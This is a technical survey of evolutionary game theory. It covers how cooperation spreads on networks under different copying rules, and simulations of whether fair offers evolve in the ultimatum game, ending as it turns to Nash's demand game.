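In the model of Wang and colleagues, which contains all three copying rules, a player sees s of its d neighbours, gives a weight θ to its own fitness and divides the remaining 1 − θ equally among those neighbours. If Fⱼ is a neighbour's fitness, Fᵢ is the player's own and the sum runs over the neighbours seen, the player copies that neighbour with probability

(1 − θ)Fⱼ / [(1 − θ)ΣF + θsFᵢ].

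Fitness is an exponential function of average payoff. Setting s = d and θ = 0 gives the death-birth rule, s = d and θ = 1/(d + 1) gives Moran-like copying, and s = 1 and θ = 1/2 gives Fermi copying.

Under weak selection, cooperators are at an advantage if

2θ(s/d)(u₀ − u₁) + (1 − θ)((s − 1)/(d − 1))(u₀ − u₂) > 0.

The first term represents competition between neighbours. It contains a 2 because this competition occurs twice for a cooperator, once when it might copy its neighbour and once when its neighbour might copy it. The second term represents competition between players two steps apart, which requires the chooser to see at least two neighbours. Since u₀ − u₁ is always negative, cooperators can gain only from the second term.

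Putting in the meeting times gives the critical ratio:

(b/c)* = [2θ(N − 1) + (1 − θ)A d(N − 2)] / [−2θ + (1 − θ)A(N − 2d)], where A = (s − 1)/(s(d − 1)).

For Moran-like copying with N = 100 and d = 4, A is 1/4 and θ is 1/5. The numerator is 39.6 + 78.4 = 118 and the denominator is −0.4 + 18.4 = 18, so the critical ratio is 118/18 ≈ 6.56. The table gives other cases for the same population.

| Neighbours seen | Weight on own fitness | Critical b/c |
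|---|---|---|
| 4 (death-birth rule) | 0 | 4.26 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.26 |
| 4 (Moran-like copying) | 1/5 | 6.56 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 7.74 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 11.47 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 14.10 |
| 1 (Fermi copying) | 1/2 | −99 |

A negative ratio means that no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. Selection instead favours spite, in which a player lowers its own payoff to harm others, if the harm is more than 99 times the player's own loss. The threshold is the same in a well-mixed population of 100, where a cooperator earns c + b/99 less than a defector.

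Players who ignore their own payoff need to see only two neighbours. Seeing more neighbours speeds up the competition between players two steps apart without changing who wins it. For players who consider their own payoff, each additional neighbour they see lowers the critical ratio by less than the one before. The third neighbour lowers it by 3.7 and the fourth by 1.2.

This explains a further result of Wang and colleagues. They simulated 100 players who each had five neighbours and saw three of them on average. If players gave some weight to their own fitness, cooperation was harder to establish when some saw one neighbour and others five than when everyone saw three. The players who saw few neighbours hurt cooperation more than those who saw many helped it. If players ignored their own fitness, the variation made no difference.

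### Games played in groups

Wang and colleagues also analysed the public goods game on networks where every player has d neighbours. Each player organises a game with all its neighbours, so every game has d + 1 members and every player takes part in d + 1 games. A contribution of 1 returns the multiplier divided by d + 1 to the contributor. If the multiplier is larger than d + 1, the contributor gets back more than it put in, and there is no longer a dilemma.

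With 100 players, four neighbours each and no triangles, the multiplier must exceed 3.77 under the death-birth rule and 4.16 under Moran-like copying for selection to favour cooperation. Both thresholds are below the group size of 5, so these rules can favour cooperation in a social dilemma. Under Fermi copying the threshold is 5.21, so selection favours cooperation only when contributing is in a player's own interest.

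Clustering makes no difference in the donation game on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, but it matters here because a player's income also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. Under the death-birth rule the threshold is

(d + 1)²(N − 2) / {[(d − 1)C + d + 3]N − 2(d + 1)²},

where C is the clustering coefficient. On a ring where everyone is linked to the two nearest players on each side, C is 1/2 and the threshold drops from 3.77 to 3.06.

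Wang and colleagues report that the effect of information reverses when clustering is low. Players then do more for cooperation by giving more weight to their own payoff and looking at fewer neighbours. The reversal happens when C is below

(d² + d + 2 − 2N) / [(N − 1)(d − 1)].

A clustering coefficient can't be negative, so the reversal requires 2N to be less than d² + d + 2. In a population of 100, this means everyone must have at least 14 neighbours. By Wang and colleagues' formula, then, the reversal occurs only on networks with many connections for their size, although they attribute it to sparse connections.

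It also never occurs in a real dilemma. When C is exactly at the critical value, the weight on a player's own payoff makes no difference, and the threshold is (d + 1)(N − 1)/(N − d − 1), which is larger than the group size of d + 1. When C is lower and players give some weight to others' payoffs and see at least two neighbours, either the threshold is higher still or no multiplier suffices. With 100 players, 14 neighbours each and no triangles, the thresholds range only from about 17.5 to 17.6, for groups of 15. In the public goods dilemma, as in the donation game, cooperation therefore has the best chance when players ignore their own payoff.

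Wang and Su (2024) derived weak-selection conditions for public goods games on any network. They found that these games can support cooperation on almost all networks, including star-shaped ones, where pairwise games do not. Players in a group game might also copy based on a whole group's success. *When groups attract* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work in which copying based purely on group success was best for cooperation. It models how copying based on individual success competes with copying based on group success when players can switch between the two.

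### A replicator equation for networks

The critical ratios apply to games in which cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by the same amount. For other games, Ohtsuki and Nowak derived a version of the replicator equation for large networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, at least three. It has the same form as the equation for a well-mixed population, but adds a correction h to a cooperator's payoff against a defector and subtracts h from the defector's payoff against a cooperator.

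With the payoffs 1, S, T and 0, the corrections are:

- Fermi copying: h = (1 + S − T)/(d − 2)
- Moran-like copying: h = (d + 3 + 3S − 3T)/[(d + 3)(d − 2)]
- Death-birth rule: h = (d + 1 + S − T)/[(d + 1)(d − 2)]

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* gives the death-birth correction for arbitrary payoffs. All three corrections shrink as the number of neighbours, d, grows, and when d is very large the dynamics reduce to the ordinary replicator equation.

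The correction can turn one game into another. In a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, a cooperator earns −1 against a defector, and a defector earns 5 against a cooperator. With four neighbours each, the death-birth correction is 1.4, which raises the cooperator's payoff to 0.4 and lowers the defector's to 3.6. Two cooperators still earn 4 each, and two defectors still earn nothing. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so cooperators take over.

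The next table applies the equation to the snowdrift game and stag hunt used as examples earlier, again with four neighbours each.

| Copying rule | Snowdrift, T = 1.6, S = 0.4: lasting share of cooperators | Stag hunt, T = 0.8, S = −0.6: tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | 40% | 75% |
| Fermi copying | 30% | 100% |
| Moran-like copying | 64% | 50% |
| Death-birth rule | 78% | 30% |

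A tipping point of 100% means that cooperation can't spread from any mixed start.

Under the death-birth rule, h is positive for every S and T in the range that Roca and colleagues studied, so the network always helps cooperators. Under Fermi copying, the sign of h depends on whether 1 + S is greater than T, so the network helps whichever strategy does better in a population split evenly between the two. In Hauert and Doebeli's snowdrift games, where S = 2 − T, cooperation should therefore rise for T below 1.5 and fall for T above it, whatever the number of neighbours.

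Ohtsuki and Nowak note that this agrees qualitatively with Hauert and Doebeli's finding that space can inhibit cooperation, but that a numerical comparison is difficult because those simulations didn't use weak selection. In Roca and colleagues' simulations of the same games with proportional imitation and eight neighbours, the change came at about 1.15.

A prisoner's dilemma can also end in a mixture of cooperators and defectors. In one of Ohtsuki and Nowak's examples, where each player has three neighbours and strategies spread by the death-birth rule, half the players cooperate in the long run. In another, the outcome depends on whether the starting share of cooperators is above 5/7.

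Researchers have since extended the equation. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* covers populations in which the number of neighbours per player differs between communities. The death-birth threshold for b/c is then the average number of neighbours across the population. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* derives equations for games with any number of players, in which a strategy's growth depends on how its payoff compares with the payoffs of players one step away.

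### Uneven and layered networks

On real networks people differ in how many neighbours they have. In 2017 Benjamin Allen and colleagues published a death-birth condition for any network. Write tₙ for the expected time until the lines of descent from the two ends of an n-step walk meet. Cooperation is favoured if

b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁),

provided that t₃ is greater than t₁. For the population of 100 with four neighbours each, this gives 98/(122 − 99), the familiar 4.26. On an uneven network each pair of players has its own meeting time, and one finds them all by solving a system of linear equations. With 100 players there are 4,950 pairs, which is easy for a computer.

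If t₃ is less than t₁, selection favours spite instead, and no benefit, however large, can help cooperators. Bhaumik and Masuda (2026) found in *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks* that this is common in very small populations. They examined every network of six players, and fewer than 20% of the cases could support cooperation. All of their random networks of 15 players could support it when each pair was linked with a probability of at most 0.4, and 88% could when that probability was 0.5.

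Selection does not easily favour cooperation in their two real networks. In a law firm of 71 people, b/c would have to exceed 52.4 for selection to favour cooperation, about what the formula for equal degrees gives when each person has 21 or 22 neighbours. In a school class of 29, the critical ratio was −89.5. Real groups can be so densely connected that fixed neighbours give cooperators little or no help under the death-birth rule.

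Variation in the number of neighbours also seems to help cooperation less here than in the simulations with hubs. Wang and colleagues simulated populations of 100 with six neighbours on average, in which players ignored their own payoff. The critical ratio was higher on scale-free networks (about 7.2) than when everyone had exactly six neighbours (6.68). They averaged payoffs over neighbours, which removes the advantage that hubs have when players add payoffs up. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) report in *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation* that variation in the number of neighbours can promote cooperation if the links change over time, although earlier work suggested that it hinders cooperation on fixed networks.

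People also belong to several networks at once. Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2020) modelled this in *Evolution of prosocial behavior in multilayer populations*, letting each person behave differently in each network, or layer. In their model, success in one layer makes a person more likely to be copied in the others. They found that this coupling tends to promote cooperation, and can do so in every layer even if each layer alone would disfavour cooperation.

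Bhaumik and Masuda asked whether the second layer needs to contain a dilemma. In their model, players play the donation game in one layer and hold either an old or a new opinion in the other. They earn 1 for holding the old opinion and some other fixed amount for the new one. Both layers use the death-birth rule, and a player's total income determines how often others copy that player in each layer.

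Coupling shifts the critical ratio, but often only modestly. In a ring of ten players, the ratio is 8/3, or about 2.67, without the opinion layer. It falls to 2.57 if the new opinion has a payoff of 2, but lowering it to 1.74 requires a payoff of 10.78. In the law firm, cooperation also becomes easier when the new opinion has a higher payoff than the old one.

In about 63% of the six-player cases that could support cooperation, however, a better new opinion made cooperation harder and a worse one made it easier. The direction depends on the network and on who first holds the new opinion, so an attempt to promote cooperation this way could make it harder instead. Bhaumik and Masuda describe coupling as a possible way to engineer cooperation, but acknowledge that how to manipulate the opinion layer is still an open question.

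### Why cooperators survive in simulations under Fermi copying

The proofs show that Fermi copying never favours cooperators in the donation game on networks with equal degrees. Yet in Hauert and Szabó's simulations with the same game and rule, cooperators survived on a square lattice when b/c was above about 48. Both results can be correct, because cooperators can survive without being favoured and the simulations used much stronger selection than the proofs assume.

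Hauert and Szabó measured the lasting share of cooperators on a very large lattice, while the proofs compare fixation probabilities. As in the well-mixed snowdrift game, cooperators can keep a lasting share even when they do worse on fixation probability.

The starting arrangement is a less likely explanation, although simulations usually start with many cooperators and the proofs start with one. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) proved in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that weak selection never favours cooperation under birth-death updating, whatever the initial arrangement of cooperators and defectors. Ohtsuki and Nowak showed that Fermi copying behaves like birth-death updating under weak selection.

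The strength of selection matters more. At Hauert and Szabó's noise level of 0.1, a player almost always copies a neighbour who earned one unit more, whereas under weak selection it would do so barely more than half the time. The proofs also average payoffs over the arrangements that random copying produces, in which a cooperator and a neighbouring defector have the same average number of cooperating neighbours. Strong selection changes these arrangements by quickly removing exposed cooperators and leaving those in compact groups.

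At a straight border between cooperators and defectors on the square lattice, a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b − 4c, while the defector beside it has one and earns b. The cooperator therefore earns more when b/c exceeds 2. Real borders are ragged and many cooperators on them earn less, so this example doesn't predict the threshold of 48. But it shows that a cooperator can earn more than the defector next to it, which never happens on average in the arrangements that the proofs use.

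Simulations agree with the proofs where they approach weak selection. Szabó and colleagues found that as noise grows without limit on the square lattice, the range of prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperators survive shrinks to nothing. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* reports that, with four neighbours per player, the multiplier cooperators need rises towards 5 as noise increases. The weak-selection threshold for Fermi copying in a large population is also 5. Bhaumik and Masuda's simulations matched the critical ratios predicted by their death-birth results at a selection strength of 0.02. At 0.2 the simulations deviated considerably from the predictions, although coupling the layers still helped cooperation.

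These proofs don't cover best-neighbour copying or proportional imitation. Shrinking all payoffs by the same factor brings Fermi copying close to random copying, but it has no effect on these two rules. The condition that b/c must exceed the number of neighbours therefore doesn't directly apply to Nowak and May's lattices, or to most of the simulations by Roca and colleagues.

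## Simulations of the ultimatum game: do fair offers spread?

A cooperator in the donation game pays a cost whatever the other player does, but a generous proposer in the ultimatum game can earn more than one who makes low offers. This is because responders may refuse a low offer and leave both players with nothing. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) reports that in experiments most proposers offer 40% to 50% of the sum, and about half of responders reject offers below 30%. Researchers have used simulations to test whether copying better-paid neighbours could lead a population to behave like this.

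In most of these models, the sum to be divided is 1 and a strategy consists of two numbers. The offer p is the share a player gives away as proposer, and the demand q is the smallest share it accepts as responder. Two players who meet play twice, once in each role. If both offers are accepted, each player earns 1 − p, using its own p, plus the other player's offer.

### Why low offers win without neighbours

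Nowak and colleagues begin with a simplified game that has only a high share h and a low share l, both below one half. A selfish player offers l and accepts anything. A fair player offers h and refuses l. A generous player offers h but accepts l. (A player who offers l but refuses it from others never does better than a selfish one, and selection removes it.)

With h = 0.4 and l = 0.1, two selfish players earn 1 each from their two games, and so do two fair players. If a selfish player meets a fair one, only the fair player's high offer is accepted, which gives the selfish player 0.4 and the fair player 0.6. Under the replicator equation, fair players increase if they make up more than 40% of the population, so an established population of them can resist selfish newcomers.

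Generous players remove this protection. While everyone offers h, nobody's demand matters, so fair and generous players earn the same and their shares of the population drift randomly. When a selfish player appears, generous players gain an advantage over fair ones, because they earn 0.7 from a selfish player and fair players earn only 0.6. Once more than two thirds of the population are generous, a selfish player does better than everyone else, since it earns 1.3 from each generous player, and the whole population eventually becomes selfish.

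The same thing happens when offers and demands can take any value. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes how, under selection alone, responders generally evolve to accept any positive offer. Proposers then have no reason to offer much.

### When players demand exactly what they offer

Some models set p = q, so that nobody accepts less than they would give. This excludes generous players by assumption and makes the game easy to work out.

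Suppose some players offer and demand p₁ and the others a smaller share. When the two types meet, the higher offerer refuses the low offer, while its own offer succeeds. The higher offerer therefore earns 1 − p₁ and the lower one p₁. Two players of the same type earn 1 each. If x is the share of higher offerers in a well-mixed population, their average payoff minus that of the others is

[x + (1 − x)(1 − p₁)] − [xp₁ + (1 − x)] = x − p₁.

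The higher offer spreads only once its share of the population exceeds p₁. A few players who offer 40% in a large population offering 30% would disappear, even though they earn more than any 30% player they meet. As in a stag hunt, players earn more by matching the majority, but here both uniform populations earn the same.

On a lattice, higher offerers can form a local majority. At a straight border where each player has eight neighbours, a higher offerer has five neighbours of its own type and three of the other, so it earns 5 + 3(1 − p₁) = 8 − 3p₁. A lower offerer at the border earns 5 + 3p₁. The higher offerer therefore earns more whenever p₁ is below one half, however few of its type there are elsewhere. Proportional imitation and Fermi copying, which compare two neighbours at a time, thus tend to spread the higher offer across such a border until offers reach one half.

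Ohtsuki and Nowak's replicator equation for networks gives a smaller version of this advantage. When each player has four neighbours, copying follows the Fermi rule and selection is weak, an offer of 40% spreads once 30% of players make it, compared with 40% of players in a well-mixed population.

Best-neighbour copying can keep the same border from moving. In the ultimatum game with p = q, players behind the border on either side earn 8. Each border player has a neighbour on their own side who earns 8, and their neighbours across the border all earn less, so they keep their offer. Clusters of cooperators, by contrast, can advance under this rule because the defectors behind the border earn little or nothing.

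Iranzo, Román and Sánchez (2011), in *The spatial Ultimatum game revisited*, found this freezing in simulations where each player had four neighbours. When players copied their best-paid neighbour without errors, many different offers survived side by side on a 40×40 lattice. The average offer was 32%, close to the one-third offer that earns most at the start. If offers are initially spread evenly from 0 to 1, a player whose offer p equals their acceptance threshold q earns on average p(1 − p) per neighbour as proposer and (1 − p²)/2 as responder, and the total is largest at p = 1/3.

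A copying error of at most 0.001 changed the average to 50%. With errors, no two players have the same number, so one of the two offers between any pair is rejected, and the player with the slightly higher number earns 1 − p against the other's p. Raising one's offer slightly is therefore an advantage until it reaches one half. Proportional imitation gave 48% without errors and 50% with them.

These results are not evidence that space produces fairness, because populations with p = q usually evolve fair offers without spatial structure. Iranzo and colleagues point this out, and Page and Nowak had shown it in 2002. The assumption that p = q is the main reason offers become fair, because it rules out the undemanding responders who allow low offers to spread.

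### Offers on rings, lattices and random networks

Letting offers and demands evolve separately is a harder test. Page, Nowak and Sigmund did this in *The spatial Ultimatum game* (2000), using Moran-like copying on a ring and a square lattice. Offers fell to low levels in a well-mixed population but not in the spatial ones. Iranzo and colleagues put the offers in the spatial populations at around 34%.

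In the thesis *Evolutionary dynamics of the ultimatum game*, supervised by Karen Page, Wedgwood (2010) rebuilt these simulations and added random networks. Each generation, players played all their neighbours in both roles, then used Moran-like copying with a small random change to both numbers. The table gives averages between generations 10,000 and 100,000.

| Population | Neighbours | Offer | Demand |
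|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed, 100 players, copying errors up to 0.005 | everyone | 8–11% | 5–7% |
| Random network, 100 players | 4 | 10% | 8% |
| Random network, 100 players | 8 | 11% | 9% |
| Ring, 100 players | 2 | 42% | 39% |
| Ring, 100 players | 4 | 29% | 27% |
| Ring, 100 players | 8 | 24% | 22% |
| Square lattice, 100 players | 4 | 24% | 22% |
| Square lattice, 10,000 players | 4 | 33% | 30% |

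As in Roca and colleagues' simulations, the random networks separate the effect of how players are arranged from the effect of having few partners. Offers on these networks are no higher than in a well-mixed population, but they are more than twice as high on a lattice of the same size where each player also has four neighbours. Under this copying rule, high offers therefore need an arrangement that lets players with similar strategies cluster.

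Average offers on the ring fall as players gain neighbours, although Wedgwood suspects that some of these averages were still rising when the runs stopped. Using a different simulation, *Strong reciprocity, social structure, and the evolution of fair allocations* also found that fair offers evolved in a line of players and that average offers fell as players gained neighbours.

The shape of clusters explains why offers on a lattice stop rising near one third, although a straight border would allow one half. In a 3×3 block of players who offer p₁ and refuse the lower offers around them, each player has four neighbours. The centre player earns 4, the players in the middle of each side earn 4 − p₁, and the corner players, who face two outsiders, earn 4 − 2p₁. The outsiders touching the block earn 3 + p₁. Page and colleagues calculated that, under Moran-like copying, such a block tends to grow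 if p₁ is below 0.342. On a ring, where each player has two neighbours, blocks have no corners. A pair of higher offerers tends to grow at offers up to 0.43, and a long block at offers up to 0.5, which fits the simulated 42%.

In Wedgwood's lattice runs, offers first fell, then climbed as clusters of players who made higher offers formed and spread. The lattice therefore raised offers rather than just preserving high ones from the random start.

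*Spatial Ultimatum Games, collaborations and the evolution of fairness* (Killingback and Studer, 2001) extended the game to tasks that individuals do better together than alone, such as hunting. Iranzo and colleagues describe the outcome as similar to Page and colleagues' result.

### Changing the copying rule

Iranzo and colleagues also let p and q evolve separately, under best-neighbour copying and proportional imitation. They ran each version 10,000 times, for up to 40,000 generations. In some versions each pair of neighbours played once in each role, and in others chance decided who proposed, so a player might propose twice to the same neighbour. The averages on the 40×40 lattice were:

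| Copying rule | Roles | Copying error | Offer | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-neighbour copying | one each | none | 18.4% | 18.3% |
| Best-neighbour copying | one each | up to 0.001 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Best-neighbour copying | random | none | 35.4% | 34.1% |
| Best-neighbour copying | random | up to 0.001 | 33.6% | 33.0% |
| Proportional imitation | one each | none | 40.4% | 36.6% |
| Proportional imitation | one each | up to 0.001 | 40.1% | 38.3% |
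| Proportional imitation | random | none | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| Proportional imitation | random | up to 0.001 | 37.7% | 35.7% |

In six of the eight versions, offers settled between 34% and 41%, with demands just below them. Players therefore came to demand nearly what they offered, even though the rules did not require p = q.

Iranzo and colleagues explain this in two steps. At the start, when strategies are random, players who offer and demand almost nothing earn no more than average, and they soon disappear. After that, a player succeeds by earning more than its neighbours. A player who accepts 0.3 leaves 0.7 to the neighbour who made the offer, and that neighbour is one of the few players it competes with. Iranzo and colleagues treat each pair of neighbours as an isolated contest and estimate that the best strategy has p and q equal, between one quarter and one half.

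Offers can fall afterwards, as the 1.5% in the second row shows. Once everyone has almost the same strategy, a player with a slightly lower demand accepts a few more offers and earns a little more. Best-neighbour copying responds to any difference in earnings, however small, so demands gradually fall and offers follow. Under proportional imitation or random roles, chance outweighs these small advantages. However, Iranzo and colleagues estimate that a lower demand is an advantage on average only while offers are above 20%, so this argument doesn't explain why offers fell almost to zero.

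They conclude that high offers persist in their other runs because evolution nearly stops once the population has converged. Their fair offers are therefore weaker evidence than Wedgwood's, which rose from a low point. Larger copying errors or much longer runs might still bring offers down.

On a 10×10 lattice under proportional imitation, with one role each and no errors, offers averaged 32% but demands only 22%. In some of these runs demands ended up near zero, probably because a population this small may start without anyone who both offers and demands about a quarter. Iranzo and colleagues note that people's demands are also well below their offers, and suggest that human behaviour may have evolved in small groups.

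### How finely players can divide the sum

In the simulations so far, an offer could be any number between 0 and 1. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012) instead divided this range into equal levels and had players copy a neighbour's level. In their paper, *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness*, "accuracy" means the number of levels and is unrelated to the noise K in Fermi copying, which they kept at 0.1. Each player had four neighbours on a square lattice.

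With three or five levels, the two meanest strategies survived together. Both had the lowest possible demand, but one had the lowest offer and the other offered one level more. With more than five levels, a single strategy took over the lattice, and how fair it was depended on the number of levels. The table gives the midpoints of the levels that won most often.

| Number of levels | Winning offer | Winning demand |
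|---|---|---|
| 11 | 32% | 23% |
| 21 | 40% | 36% |
| 41 | 45% | 43% |
| 81 | 46% | 45% |
| 161 | 48% | 47% |

With many levels, Fermi copying leads to fairer offers than Moran-like copying or proportional imitation did in the other studies. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman found in 2008 that offers fell to the selfish level on small-world networks, and Iranzo and colleagues attributed this to long links breaking up clusters. But the result for Fermi copying held when Szolnoki and colleagues rewired 10% of the links at random, so a modest number of long links evidently does not always break up clusters.

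In a second paper, *Defense mechanisms of empathetic players in the spatial ultimatum game*, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012) asked how well fair players withstand one particular competitor. They first used five types whose offer p equalled their demand q, one for each fifth of the range, again with Fermi copying at K = 0.1. The fair type, between 40% and 60%, always took over the lattice. They then added a sixth type whose offer and demand were fixed but could differ from each other.

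If this newcomer demanded more than it offered, or offered more than 82%, it died out and the fair type still won. Otherwise, the fair type never took over. Sometimes the newcomer won, sometimes it coexisted with one or two other types, and sometimes three types displaced one another in a cycle. For example, with a newcomer that offered 2% and accepted anything, the players between 20% and 40% displaced those below 20%, those below 20% displaced the newcomer, and the newcomer displaced the players between 20% and 40%. With a newcomer that offered 81% and demanded 53.6%, even players who gave away 60% to 80% survived.

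Some of the newcomer's strength may come from the set-up. Each time a player copies one of the five original types, it draws a new number from that type's fifth of the range. Two players of the same original type therefore almost never have the same number, so one of their two offers fails and they earn 0.5 each on average. The newcomer's numbers never vary, so two newcomers accept each other's offers and earn 1 each. A simulation in which players copied the exact numbers of all six types would show how much of the fair type's weakness remains.

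### Spite

A responder who refuses an offer of 0.3 loses 0.3 but makes the proposer lose 0.7. Refusing can therefore be worthwhile for a responder who wants to do better than others rather than earn more, even without caring about fairness. Some researchers explain fair offers by this kind of spite.

In a well-mixed population the effect is tiny. Refusing an offer p lowers the average payoff of the other N − 1 players by (1 − p)/(N − 1). The responder loses p by refusing, so its relative position improves only if p is smaller than this reduction, which means p < 1/N. Nowak and colleagues cite this threshold from Huck and Oechssler (1999) and conclude that spite can matter only in very small groups.

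A player on a lattice does compete within a very small group. Suppose each player has four neighbours, and one demanding player refuses offers of p from all of them. It loses 4p and each neighbour loses 1 − p, so it loses less than each neighbour if p is below 20%. Spite is therefore part of the lattice's effect, and the two explanations overlap. But the lattice simulations reached offers of 33% and more, well above what a lone player could enforce by refusing. The rest of the effect must come from clusters, whose members refuse outsiders' offers but accept each other's.

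Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, studied spite without spatial clusters, using finite populations divided into groups, with some migration between them, under weak selection. They started with selfish players and fair players, who offered half, and found the two equally common on average. They then added other strategies one at a time. Adding generous players gave the selfish ones an advantage, because generous players accept low offers. Adding spiteful players, who offer little and refuse low offers, cancelled that advantage. Fair players came out ahead only when Zhang and Fu added a further type that offered half and refused offers that were too high as well as too low.

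Both motives exist among real people. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) looked at how people who reject low offers divide a sum when the other person has no say. Some divided it fairly, while others behaved spitefully.

### Random error

Copying errors can raise offers even in a population without neighbours. When Wedgwood allowed errors of up to 0.05 in a well-mixed population of 100, the average offer rose to 27%, and with errors of up to 0.1 it reached 32%. That is about the same as the average offer on the lattice of 10,000 players, but the average demand was only 13%, compared with 30% on the lattice.

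Errors raise offers by keeping some demanding responders in the population. Suppose that demands are spread evenly between 0 and 30%. An offer of p, up to 30%, is accepted with probability p/0.3 and then leaves the proposer with 1 − p, so the proposer's expected income rises until p reaches 30%. The best offer is therefore 30%, enough to satisfy even the most demanding responders and twice the average demand.

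In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013), Rand, Tarnita and colleagues argued that randomness helps fairness evolve. Reuell (2013) reports in *When fairness prevails* that uncertainty was the key to fairness in their computer simulations of evolution. Zhang and Fu cite the result as showing that fairness can evolve in a finite population without spatial structure, reputation or repeated play. Rand and colleagues also ran an experiment with people. Participants who were less certain about others' success made higher offers and demands. Those who saw others behave inconsistently made higher offers, but their demands did not differ.

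In models with a lot of randomness, an average offer near one half is weak evidence that anything favours fairness. If errors produce new offers evenly between 0% and 100% and payoffs have no influence, the average is still 50%. The distribution of offers is more informative, because people's offers cluster between 40% and 50%, whereas pure error would spread them over the whole range.

Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita (2015), in *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder*, compared the effects of space and randomness in one model. Proposers and responders were separate species, with one pair at each site of a two-dimensional grid. Weaker selection, which gives chance a larger role, generally favoured fairer strategies, and whether players interacted locally or with the whole population then made no significant difference. Under stronger selection, local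 interaction produced fairer strategies than interaction with the whole population. Space therefore seems to promote fairness mainly when payoffs strongly influence which strategies spread, as they do in most of the lattice simulations.

A random starting population can have much the same effect as continuing errors. *Imitation of Success Leads to Cost of Living Mediated Fairness* by Chen, Belmonte and Griffin (2020) illustrates this with a model in which 150 players meet at random, not on a lattice, and save what they earn. Each round, a fixed cost of living reduces their savings. Players who run out of money die, and the offspring of others replace them, with richer players more likely to reproduce. Survivors adopt a weighted average of the offers and demands of all richer players, giving most weight to the richest.

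At the start, offers and demands are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the chance that an offer p is accepted equals p. A player's income as proposer is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½. The best demand is zero. Early on, the best-paid players tend to be those who offer around half and accept nearly anything, and the others move towards them. After about 80 of the 300 rounds, most offers are accepted. Averaging creates no new extremes, so no player is left to offer less than the common offer.

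With a cost of living of 0.1 per round, 90% of runs ended with offers of 42–54% and demands of 15–31%. With a cost of 0.4, offers fell to 28–41%, while demands hardly changed. Above 0.5, the population collapses because players can't earn more than half a unit per round on average. These demands are closer to people's than those in the lattice simulations. But the fair offers depend heavily on a starting population in which half the players demand more than 50%, and Chen and colleagues do not explain where such demands come from.

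### Reputation and repeated play

Reputation directly counteracts the drift towards undemanding responders. Nowak and colleagues modified their simplified game so that high offerers reduce their offers by a small average amount, a, to responders known to accept low offers. Fair players then earn more than generous ones in a population of high offerers, which stops the drift. Against selfish players, the share that fair players need to spread falls from h to h − a, for example from 40% to 30% when h = 0.4 and a = 0.1.

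They also simulated the full range of offers in a well-mixed population of 100. Players proposed and responded about 50 times each per generation, and a fraction w of the population learned of each accepted offer. A proposer offered the smaller of its own p and the lowest share it knew the responder had accepted, and occasionally tried a little less. Offers and demands stayed close to zero when w = 0 and rose towards one half as w increased.

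Offers stop at one half because Nowak and colleagues allowed only strategies in which p and q add up to no more than 1. They reasoned that players should not expect more as responders than they keep as proposers. Without this restriction, reputation would push offers up to almost the whole sum, because a proposer with perfect information would have to meet whatever the responder demands.

*Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* finds that responders who always reject unfair offers can build a reputation that sustains fair offers, even if others must pay to learn about past rejections.

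In two models from 2026, players meet the same partner repeatedly. In one, *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026), proposers and responders form separate well-mixed populations and choose between an equal share and a low one. Each player's move can depend on its partner's last move. In a single game, selfish pairs are evolutionarily stable and fair pairs are not. In repeated games, fair pairs can resist selfish newcomers, and the strategies that keep offers fair depend on the expected number of rounds. Below a critical number, both sides keep offers fair by repeating their partner's last move. Above it, proposers still follow the responder's last demand, but responders always demand an equal share.

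*Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) adds to the game a natural resource that the proposer owns and the responder helps to harvest. A successful deal depletes the resource, while a refusal gives it time to recover. If the resource grows quickly, fair behaviour mostly prevails. If it grows slowly, spiteful behaviour dominates whenever the resource is depleted. The resulting refusals let the resource recover, and repeated play then favours fairness again. Spite helps here by protecting the resource, rather than by improving anyone's position relative to their neighbours.

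The two 2026 models, the model of reputation by Nowak and colleagues, and the model of living costs by Chen and colleagues are all non-spatial. Fair offers can spread in them without a lattice, so fairness in people is not evidence that they learned it by copying neighbours. The explanations differ more in the demands they produce than in the offers. On lattices of 1,600 players or more, demands usually end up within a few percentage points of offers, whereas large copying errors or random starting demands leave a wide gap, like the one found among people.

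## Simulations of dividing a cake: do equal shares spread?

The demand game goes back to a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash. Unlike in the ultimatum game, both players have the same role. Each claims some slices of a ten-slice cake without knowing what the other will claim. If the claims add up to ten or fewer, both players get what they claimed; otherwise neither gets anything. A fair player claims 5 slices, a modest player fewer and a greedy player more.

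Self-interest alone doesn't single out the equal split. If one player is sure to claim 7, the other does best by claiming 3, and neither can then gain by changing only their own claim. Yet Alexander and Skyrms (1999) report in *Bargaining with Neighbors* that people who play this game in experiments split equally. The philosopher Brian Skyrms argued in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) that evolution, through inheritance or copying, could explain this habit and might begin to explain our concept of justice.

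### How greedy and modest players sustain each other

Suppose players can claim only 4, 5 or 6, and the population is large and well-mixed. If nearly everyone claims 5, those players earn 5 each, a newcomer who claims 4 earns 4, and one who claims 6 earns nothing. Under the replicator equation, both kinds of newcomer therefore die out.

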